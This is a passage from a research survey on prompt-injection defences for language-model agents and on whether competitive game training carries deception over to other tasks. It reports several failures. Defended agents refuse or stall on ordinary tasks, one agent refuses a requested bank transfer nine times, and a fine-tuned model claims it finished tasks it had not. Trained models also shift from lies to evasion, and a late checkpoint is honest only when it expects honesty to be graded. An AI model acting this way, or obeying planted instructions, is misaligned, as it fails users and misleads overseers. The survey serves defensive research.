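Self-play exposes a driving policy to some exploitation. If careful copies of the policy always gave way, aggressive copies would learn to push in, and the careful ones would have to adapt. But this adaptation stops when training ends. If a company then leaves the policy unchanged, other drivers can keep learning how it behaves.

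Making the cars more assertive only partly solves the problem. A robotaxi can move forward early to show that it is going first, but it still has to brake if the other driver keeps coming, and a driver who knows this can ignore the signal. The robotaxi could deter such drivers by sometimes refusing to brake, but it would then risk hitting someone who hadn't seen it.

Fraudsters who stage crashes are a different problem, and how developers assign blame in training may affect how well a policy copes with them. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) penalise only the car at fault, normally the one behind. They contrast this with earlier self-play work and report that it made training more stable. Under this rule, a car that brakes suddenly and gets hit from behind receives no collision penalty, so the car behind has to learn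 to leave a safe gap. That should help against fraudsters, but the car in front has little reason to learn to avoid tailgaters, which Gigaflow's policy did learn to do.

Assertiveness can also be a mistake when someone has a good reason to block the road. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, a robotaxi company operating in 15 US cities, keeps encountering situations its cars aren't prepared for. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall over problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where people direct traffic. California had recently banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

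A row of slow cars across a freeway could be a police roadblock, a group of inattentive drivers or an attempt to trap the autonomous car behind them. Looking for a way past may be sensible if the drivers are inattentive, but the car should stay behind the police. If a policy has learned only from driving among copies of itself that are trying to reach their own destinations, its training has included no drivers whose job is to hold it back.

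## How training against prompt injection changes agents on harmless tasks

The driving policies in the previous section learned to rely on other drivers, but developers often try to teach language-model agents the opposite habit. These agents call tools, such as programs that search the web, read email or make payments, and then read the output. That output may contain an error message, a helpful instruction from a colleague or a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an outsider has planted to redirect the agent. All three arrive as text through the same channel, just as a branch, a helper and a thief all look alike to a delivery robot's obstacle sensor.

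An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool output would be hard to hijack, but it would also fail at many ordinary tasks. For example, if a user asks the agent to change a password and the website displays an instruction to enter an emailed code, the user wants the agent to follow it. Researchers have therefore tested whether training against prompt injection makes agents worse at harmless tasks.

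### What the training rewards

Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and train it further on examples of attacks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a target response. StruQ, a defence of this kind, puts markers around instructions and tool outputs so the model can learn to treat them differently.

In preference optimisation, each example has a preferred response and a rejected one. SecAlign, a defence of this kind, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, give an example in which the user asks for a file's contents and the file includes an order to delete everything. The rejected response obeys the order, while the preferred one declines to carry out instructions from a file. If x is the text the model has read, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO increases:

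log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Here, π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability before training. Suppose the preferred response starts at 20% and the rejected one at 10%, and training lowers them to 10% and 1%. The quantity then rises from 0 to about 1.6, even though the preferred response has become less likely. The 19 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to other responses, which could include needless refusals.

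The training examples also encourage distrust. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAISED* that defence training consistently discourages models from following planted directions but gives them much less reason to act on legitimate guidance from the same source. A model can therefore do well in training by never acting on directions in tool outputs, without learning to tell legitimate directions from planted ones. In Li and Zhao's example, the preferred response doesn't list the file's contents, so the model learns to abandon the user's task as well as the attacker's.

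### Matched comparisons on small models

Li and Zhao compared defended and undefended models on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and messaging. The tasks contained no real attacks, but they added attack-like phrases to 30% of tool outputs to test whether the models would overreact. Each agent had ten steps, and the software prompted it to try again after a refusal or an invalid command.

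| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's version of SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The agents' first actions are the clearest evidence of damage. The agents hadn't yet read any tool outputs, so the added phrases could not have affected them. SecAlign's failures here were refusals. When the user asked one agent to find a quarterly report, it replied that it couldn't access files, although it had tools to do so. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, which look more like lost skill than suspicion.

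Li and Zhao argue that an early failure leads to repeated failures until the agent runs out of steps. This doesn't fit StruQ on Llama, which failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them. SecAlign on Mistral began properly in more than half of its 97 tasks but completed only one. In one example, an agent checked a bank balance as instructed, then refused nine times to make the transfer the user had asked for. The added phrases may have caused some of these later failures, so the completion rates probably exaggerate the harm to agents working with ordinary tool outputs.

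The completion rates may also overstate how often agents succeed. Completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100% for every model, so tasks finished with a wrong answer probably count as completed.

Meta's version completed one percentage point fewer tasks than undefended Llama-3-8B, but this is not an exact before-and-after comparison because Meta built its version from the newer Llama-3.1-8B. It is designed for tool outputs to be labeled separately from the user's messages. When Li and Zhao used that label, Meta's version completed 89.7% of tasks and refused none, even though about a quarter of the tasks included attack-like phrases.

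Li and Zhao also report that SecAlign reduced Llama's refusal rate on 289 difficult attacks from 82.7% to 26.7%. But they had chosen 160 of those attacks because undefended models refused them and defended models complied. The result therefore shows a weakness in the defended models, but not that they were less secure overall.

In their tests on harmless documents, the Llama version of SecAlign refused only one of 30 ordinary technical passages that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", but 14 of 31 that also used security terms. It seems to have learned to associate attacks with a combination of topic and vocabulary.

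### The agent that stopped at the verification code

Dhouib and colleagues found a subtler problem, in which defended agents begin a task competently but stop when a tool output gives them something to do. In their main example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish without further help. A tool sends a verification code to an inbox the agent can read. The undefended agent reads the code and changes the password, while the defended one stops and asks the user for the code.

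Other tasks required agents to retry with a corrected setting given in an error message, or to publish a syllabus before opening a course. Dhouib and colleagues present seven such tasks for Google's Gemma model. The undefended model completed all seven, one trained with SecAlign++ (the later SecAlign method used for Meta's version) completed three, and one trained by supervised fine-tuning completed none. This last model sometimes reported finishing when it hadn't. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often real agents would fail this way.

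Defence training also affected answers that had nothing to do with tools. Dhouib and colleagues trained copies of Gemma on the same 5,000 examples with different objectives, then tested them on 500 general questions. They fed each copy the original model's answers and compared the two models' probabilities for each next token, a word or part of a word. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is:

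D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)], summed over all possible next tokens v

Here, q is the original model's probability and p is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two match. It averaged 0.044 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 after DPO and 0.001 after RAISED's own objective. With a longer training run, the figures rose to 0.061, 0.037 and 0.002. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove drift causes agents to fail at tasks.

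### Training towards the agent's own undisturbed behaviour

RAISED uses the undefended model as the standard for correct behaviour. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks and simulated tools. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on guidance in a tool output.
2. The frozen copy attempts each task, and a program keeps the successful attempts.
3. The frozen copy writes attacks and chooses where to put them in the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.
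4. A second copy, the student, trains on these attempts, about half of them with the attacks added.

In both cases, the student learns to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave when no attack was present. If qᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution for token i and hᵢ is the text before that token, with or without an attack, the training objective is to:

minimise over the student: Σ D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ)), summed over all tokens i in the agent's responses

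This method, called self-distillation, does not reward the student for ignoring tool outputs in general. If the frozen copy read a code and entered it, training penalizes the student for stopping to ask the user, whether or not the text contains an attack elsewhere. Training also penalizes the student for obeying an attack, because the frozen copy's input did not include the attack.

The table shows results for three models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where outside text more often contains instructions that the agent should follow. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

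| Model and benchmark | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5 / 39.5 | 77.3 / 1.1 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 61.7 / 53.4 | 45.6 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 1.6 |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 48.5 / 11.7 | 50.2 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 0.5 |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 25.0 / 17.6 | 22.2 / 7.8 | 25.0 / 1.9 |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 88.7 / 5.8 | 88.7 / 1.9 | 87.3 / 0.9 |
| Qwen, AgentDyn | 66.7 / 4.2 | 70.0 / 1.5 | 68.3 / 0.1 |

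On AgentDojo, RAISED and SecAlign++ both cut successful attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to about 1%. RAISED reduced harmless-task completion by one percentage point, while SecAlign++ reduced it by seven. On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ reduced completion by 16 points, as one would expect if the model had learned to distrust outside instructions. But it caused no reduction on AgentDojo with Nemotron or Qwen, so this kind of preference training doesn't always make agents worse at harmless tasks.

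RAISED also helped agents finish the user's task during an attack. Gemma did so in 80.5% of attacked AgentDojo runs with RAISED, compared with 64.0% without a defence. An agent that stopped whenever it suspected an attack would have resisted the attacks but scored poorly on this measure.

Dhouib and colleagues then varied the data and the objective separately. The table shows how many harmless AgentDyn tasks Gemma completed after each kind of training. Attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 2.3% of the time in every case.

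| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use examples | 17.5% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| RAISED's self-generated tasks | Not tested | 55.6% | 60.0% |

Changing either the objective or the data recovered about seven points over DPO with the existing examples. The new data helped largely because Dhouib and colleagues had prompted the model to create tasks that required following legitimate guidance. When they removed those prompts, the self-distilled model completed 56.7% of tasks, hardly more than when trained on the existing examples.

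A developer who looks only at attack success can easily miss damage to a model's other abilities. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the length of SecAlign++ training on Nemotron, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a basic programming test also fell, from 64.6% to 13.4%.

The evidence that RAISED resists attacks comes only from tests with fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that adapts its attacks to the model, but the program received too little feedback to improve its attacks, and the researchers don't count its failure as evidence of robustness. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes, including any bad decisions that model makes when there is no attacker.

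### False alarms from detectors

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and put a detector between it and its tools. The detector is usually a small classifier that removes suspicious outputs or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often 15 such detectors flagged harmless tool outputs. To ensure the outputs were harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attacks and no language model. The table shows four of the detectors. The last column shows results with each detector's threshold set so that it flags 1% of harmless outputs.

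| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks interrupted, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | AgentDojo attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

PIGuard, for example, flagged a message confirming that a password had been updated. A single false alarm is enough to interrupt a task, so tasks with more tool calls are more likely to be interrupted. AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 outputs each, so a detector that flagged 30% of outputs interrupted 69% of tasks.

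Testing detectors on ordinary prose doesn't reveal this problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Liu found that format strongly affected false alarms. In one test, removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs reduced PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%.

Detectors that caught more attacks didn't necessarily raise more false alarms. Horizon-Labs, which had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, had the best detection rate on both agent benchmarks and almost no false alarms. However, Liu's attacks didn't adapt to the detectors, and an attacker who knew the detector would probably evade it more often.

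*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) traces false alarms by probes to the choice of harmless training examples. Probes are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Developers usually train them to distinguish the moment when an agent reads an attack from other moments in the same conversation. The attacked and harmless moments also differ in timing and in the amount of text. A classifier given only such information, and none of the words, ranked attacked moments above harmless ones at least 91% of the time.

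Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example, the same moment without the attack and harmless text in the attack's format. In applications that the probes had trained on, this cut false alarms in attack-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. False alarms on harmless text in the attack's format fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. The probes still caught nearly all attacks that lacked that format.

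In new applications, the improved probes still raised few false alarms, but at the standard threshold they caught a median of only 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for ordinary probes. Some of this difference came from the threshold, because the improved probes scored everything lower in unfamiliar applications. The extra examples removed much of the problem of false alarms, but an operator would have to recalibrate the probe for each new use.

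Intervening less often also reduces the harm from false alarms. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks only consequential actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. The system measures how much less likely the action becomes when it removes the user's request, then does the same for each tool output. If a tool output affects the action more than the request does, the system cleans that output and has the agent choose again. Kim and colleagues report attack success close to zero with little loss on harmless tasks. A verification code could also trigger cleaning, because the agent can't enter the code without the tool output that contains it. The cleaning step therefore still has to recognise legitimate guidance.

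### Larger models

Li and Zhao tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the largest model Dhouib and colleagues tested had about 30 billion. The strongest commercial models resist injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

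These figures depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, even with extra safeguards.

Anthropic's system cards, which report its safety tests, give mixed results on harmless tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that date on an external prompt injection benchmark, and reports that it continued to help with harmless security tasks. But Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, refused more harmless requests in cyber-related coding tests. Sonnet 5 also refused more malicious requests, so the additional refusals of harmless ones may have come from training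 against malicious users.

Successive models differ in many ways besides injection training, so these comparisons can't isolate that training's effect on harmless tasks. The finished product's resistance may also come partly from the separate safeguards Anthropic adds to its browser agent. The system cards therefore show that a large model can be both highly resistant and useful, but not whether the same model would have been more helpful without the defence.

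### When a legitimate instruction looks like an attack

Most of the unnecessary suspicion in these experiments seems to have come from the training objective and examples. Gemma trained with RAISED resisted about as many attacks as Gemma trained with SecAlign++ and completed more harmless tasks, and the best detectors had few false alarms. But better training can't remove every false alarm, because some legitimate instructions look exactly like attacks.

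In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real, which it can't tell from the wording. They argue that an agent has to judge who is asking, whose interests are at stake and what the user has authorised, instead of trying to separate instructions from data.

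Suppose the agent receives the same email in two situations, one with a real approval and one with a false approval, and can't check which it is in. If it pays with probability p, it wrongly refuses the real request with probability 1 − p and wrongly pays the false one with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so more training can change p but can't reduce both. The best value of p depends on how harmful each error is and how common attacks are.

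In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, SecAlign taught a model to resist familiar attacks but not to stay within what the user had authorised. A user asked an email agent for a summary, without authorising it to send anything, and some of the emails invited an automatic reply. An undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters replied to 49.8% of these emails, and the SecAlign version replied to 85.1%. Both versions correctly ignored a separate set of 4,300 emails containing attacks, but the SecAlign version reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the undefended one.

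An agent can reduce both errors by getting evidence that distinguishes the two situations. It could ask the department head, check a digital signature or look up the approval in a record the sender can't edit. Each check takes time and works for only some claims, so an agent that works without supervision will still get requests it can't verify.

Past dealings can also help an agent judge what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents that had permission to handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no history of earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the unauthorised requests. After handling between one and ten legitimate requests from the same colleague, it carried out only 7.0% of the unauthorised requests and still more than 90% of the authorised ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to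 24.5%. An attacker who can shape the early exchanges could use the same effect to get the agent used to requests that the user never approved.

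## What language models carry over from competitive and cooperative training

Training against prompt injection can make an agent wary of harmless tool outputs. Training a model to beat rivals or to work with partners might affect its behaviour more widely.

Suppose a company trains a model to win customers from a competitor, and the model starts to exaggerate in its sales pitches. The change may be limited to sales pitches, or it may carry over to other tasks, so that the model also hides product faults when customers ask questions. Or the model may have acquired a general disposition to deceive whenever doing so helps it succeed. A test on new sales pitches can only show that behaviour has changed within the trained task. Researchers have to test the model on other tasks to show carry-over, and on many tasks that have little in common to show a general disposition.

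### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for changes within the trained task. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources. Training had three steps:

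1. The model writes two messages from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, comment on both messages and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that most of them chose, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the simulated people's comments.

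Another model, GPT-4o, then evaluated messages written from 1,024 new sources. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and disinformation for any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. Human reviewers checked 20 examples of each kind of judgement and agreed with its results on 18. The first three rows of the table show the paper's main results.

| Problem | Model and training | Before | After | Relative change |
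|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama, text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is convincing. It amounts to about 32 more posts out of 1,024, and the rates hardly varied when GPT-4o repeated its judgements. Deceptive sales pitches increased by only about three in 1,024, a relative rise of 14.0%. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The paper pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7%.

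The effect also depended on the model and the audience. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by details such as age, education and income, disinformation in speeches did not change on average, but deceptive pitches still rose by 18%.

Some of the disinformation may have come from carelessness. In one example, a trained model put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. Readers are misinformed either way, but a careless model and a deceptive one would probably behave differently in other tasks. El and Zou also compared the trained models with untrained ones rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning on any messages may have caused some of the change.

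Competition made the messages more persuasive. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 choices. But El and Zou tested the models only on the kinds of message they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### From one game to another

Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, measured how training on one simple two-player game carries over to others. They took 49 language models with at most three billion parameters, trained a separate copy of each on each of 15 games, and tested every copy on the other 14.

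The models learned to imitate each game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players defect. The prompts listed the payoffs but not the game's name, and used random letters instead of labels such as "cooperate".

A model's error in a game is the average squared difference between its probability for each action and the equilibrium's. The transfer score compares the errors before and after training on another game:

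transfer = log [(error before + 0.003) / (error after + 0.003)]

If training on one game cuts the error in another from 0.20 to 0.05, the score is about 1.3. If it doubles the error from 0.10 to 0.20, the score is about −0.7.

The pairing of games explained 77.1% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained only 2.8%. Transfer was among the strongest between the prisoner's dilemma and two games called Deadlock and Compromise. In all three, defecting is best whatever the other player does. But there was no meaningful transfer between these games and Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

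| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma: you / other | Harmony: you / other |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Only you cooperate | 0 / 5 | 1 / 3 |
| Only you defect | 5 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Both defect | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma might have learned a selfish rule, to choose whatever gives it the higher payoff, or a rivalrous rule, to choose whatever could leave it ahead of the other player. In Harmony, the selfish rule leads to cooperation and the rivalrous rule leads to defection. Training on the prisoner's dilemma neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed play in Harmony, so the models don't seem to have learned either rule consistently. The average effect could also be near zero because some models learned one rule and some learned the other.

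The transfer score rises both when a model defects more in the prisoner's dilemma and when it cooperates more in Harmony, so it doesn't measure cooperativeness. The models trained by imitating correct answers, without an opponent, so the experiment shows how strategies carry over between games but not how competing affects a model.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found a similar pattern after using reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model in six domains, including price bargaining and calendar scheduling. Training in one domain helped in others with a similar structure, but training in domains unlike the rest had no benefit elsewhere. Within the trained task, the model opened below its target price as a buyer 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. The transfer results measure how well the model did for itself, so they don't show whether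 it also became a tougher negotiator when scheduling meetings.

### Honesty after games of deception

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on three games in which some players have secret roles, and tested the models' honesty outside those games. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves hide among four villagers and kill one player each night. Each day, the survivors vote to execute a suspect. Players have to cooperate with their own team and defeat the other, and the hidden team has to deceive.

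Their main model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then trained by reinforcement learning with winning or losing as the reward. It played one seat alongside frozen copies of itself, against a team controlled by the larger Gemma-3-27B.

Reinforcement learning changed how the model deceived in the games. Over 240 updates, the share of the hidden team's speeches that accused a player it knew was innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share that stated something it knew was false fell from 13% to 7%. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion.

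The test outside the games used 290 conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known problem with a product's zip.

| Training | Truthful | Concealed or evaded | Stated a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation and 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Imitation and 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

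Reinforcement learning did not significantly change how often the model was truthful, but it replaced many outright lies with evasion. The model had also preferred deception that is hard to disprove in the games, so this preference seems to have carried over to a very different task. However, He and colleagues had no comparison model trained by reinforcement learning on games without deception, so the secret roles may not be the cause.

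The model's cooperative skills carried over to a new opponent better than its deceptive skills did. After 180 updates, its win rate on the majority team rose from 40.8% to 57.2% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played in training. On the hidden team, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. The model seems to have learned how to fool Gemma specifically, much as some simulated robots learned to resist only the opponent they trained against.

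Longer training also reduced carry-over to new games. From update 180 to update 240, the win rate against Gemma rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the three training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in three new ones.

### Cooperation in a survival simulation

Cooperative training had a much larger effect in *You Only Align Once*, by Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026). The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five that discuss and vote in each of ten rounds. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in one round, by five in another and by ten in a third.

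Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate persuasive arguments for cooperating written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. In versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, untrained teams cooperated 24.8% of the time, teams with one trained member 62.2%, and fully trained teams 95.6%. As a control, they used the same method to train a model on general reasoning examples. Teams of five such models cooperated only 31% of the time, so most of the effect came from the content of the cooperative examples.

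Hsing and colleagues then tested the cooperative model, without further training, in the Sugarscape simulation. Its 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Half use up sugar faster and the other half spice, so they benefit from trading with their neighbours, but either side can break an agreement. Every agent received the same prompt, which encouraged it to exploit others.

| Result | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
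|---|---|---|
| Encounters that led to a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is strong evidence that cooperation can carry over to a new task, and even override a prompt to exploit others. The two tasks did have something in common, since deciding whether to honour a trade is a small prisoner's dilemma. Hsing and colleagues also tried a game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. As the number of trained players rose from none to four, the untrained players' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4.

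The Sugarscape result doesn't show that the trained agents would be safe among exploiters, because all 100 agents in that run were copies of the trained model. In other runs, Hsing and colleagues mixed trained and untrained agents, and 76% to 83% of encounters between the two kinds led to a trade. But the untrained agents had a neutral prompt, and the trained ones had an altruistic prompt that may have helped.

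The training examples also give some reason to expect that models trained on them will be exploited. Hsing and colleagues filtered out reasoning about retaliation and favoured examples in which a team kept cooperating after the other side had defected. They report that the opposing team in their main experiments always defected. Against such a team, a team that cooperates in all ten rounds loses 150 points, while one that always defects loses 75. Cooperation still gives the better combined score, because the opponent gains the 150 points that the cooperating team loses. That may be acceptable between partners who share their winnings, but it would be a bad way to deal with an adversary such as a thief.

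Hsing and colleagues also trained a model to argue for defection. Adding one such agent to a group of untrained Llama models cut cooperation from 62% to 13%. They report this result only for the Red-Black Game, so it isn't clear whether defection would carry over to Sugarscape as cooperation did.

### Zero-sum games as reasoning practice

Researchers also use competition to improve skills that don't involve other agents. A game's rules determine who won, so no human has to grade the answers, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the model. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models this way on three text games, which involved placing marks on a grid, betting and negotiating, respectively.

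In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 more games. Their four-billion-parameter model first imitated a larger model's play, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games gave a score of 60.8, so most of the improvement didn't depend on competition.

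The 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, but not honesty or cooperation. Li and colleagues also credit SPIRAL with gains in mathematical and general reasoning, but those gains don't show how a model would treat a partner either.

Even the negotiation games in this training are zero-sum, so the rivalrous rule is correct in all of them. Real negotiations, however, often have deals that benefit both sides. A model that applied the rivalrous rule in such a negotiation might turn down a deal worth 5 to each side and choose one worth 3 to itself and 1 to the other, as in Harmony.

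### Is there a general disposition?

If training gave models a general disposition to compete or cooperate, their behaviour should be fairly consistent across games. To test this, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition.

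Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, which suggests that training matters. But developers' methods differ in many ways, so the survey can't show that competitive training made any model less cooperative.

Affonso's results don't fit a single scale from cooperative to competitive. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. Models could also cooperate for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round.

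A model's apparent disposition may also be a response to wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but their choices were mixed when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". Affonso used neutral labels, so the survey largely avoids this problem.

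Models may also deceive without being instructed to. In *Four Bridges* (2026), every leading model tested behaved deceptively in a new game, at rates from 6% to 100%. *Four Bridges* speculates that reinforcement learning may encourage deception when deception earns more reward.

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to behave badly in many other tasks. This effect, called emergent misalignment, offers some support for a general disposition. However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model's answers were more harmful the closer a question was to the training examples. They found no general direction of misalignment in the models' internal activity that transferred from one model to another. Harmful fine-tuning isn't the same as competitive training, but Caiata and colleagues' results also suggest that carry-over depends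 on how similar the tasks are.

Training may instead make a model more responsive to whatever it expects to earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model different beliefs about whether a grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. A copy from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. The difference was much smaller for a copy from early in training. The late copy could therefore seem honest in one test and dishonest in another.

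### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained matched copies of the same model to compete and to cooperate, then compared their honesty and cooperation in unfamiliar tasks. Such an experiment might work as follows:

1. Train one copy on a zero-sum game and another on a version of the game in which the players share a reward. Train a control copy on the same amount of similar text, with no reward for either winning or cooperating.
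2. Check that the copies have similar general abilities, so that a difference in skill doesn't look like a difference in attitude.
3. Give each copy new tasks with a helpful partner, with an adversary, and with no other agent but some random failures, such as a tool that sometimes stops working.
4. Use neutral labels, and vary what the copies might infer about how they will be graded.

Suspicion would have carried over from training if the competitive copy refused the partner's help or treated a broken tool as sabotage, and trust would have carried over if the cooperative copy kept giving in to the adversary. Showing a general disposition would require finding similar differences between the copies across many unrelated tasks. Another copy could be trained for its own reward in a social dilemma, because ordinary reinforcement learning among selfish agents can also lead to greedy play.

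*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that could supply some of the tests. Its agents met unfamiliar partners in new situations, such as haggling or collective action by workers. Most participants used the strategy being tested in some scenarios, and only a minority did in others. Hsing and colleagues' cooperative model could play the minority role among a majority of exploiters. But the contest's designers chose scenarios in which agents could gain by cooperating, so a test for misplaced trust would also need opponents with whom cooperating never benefits the model.

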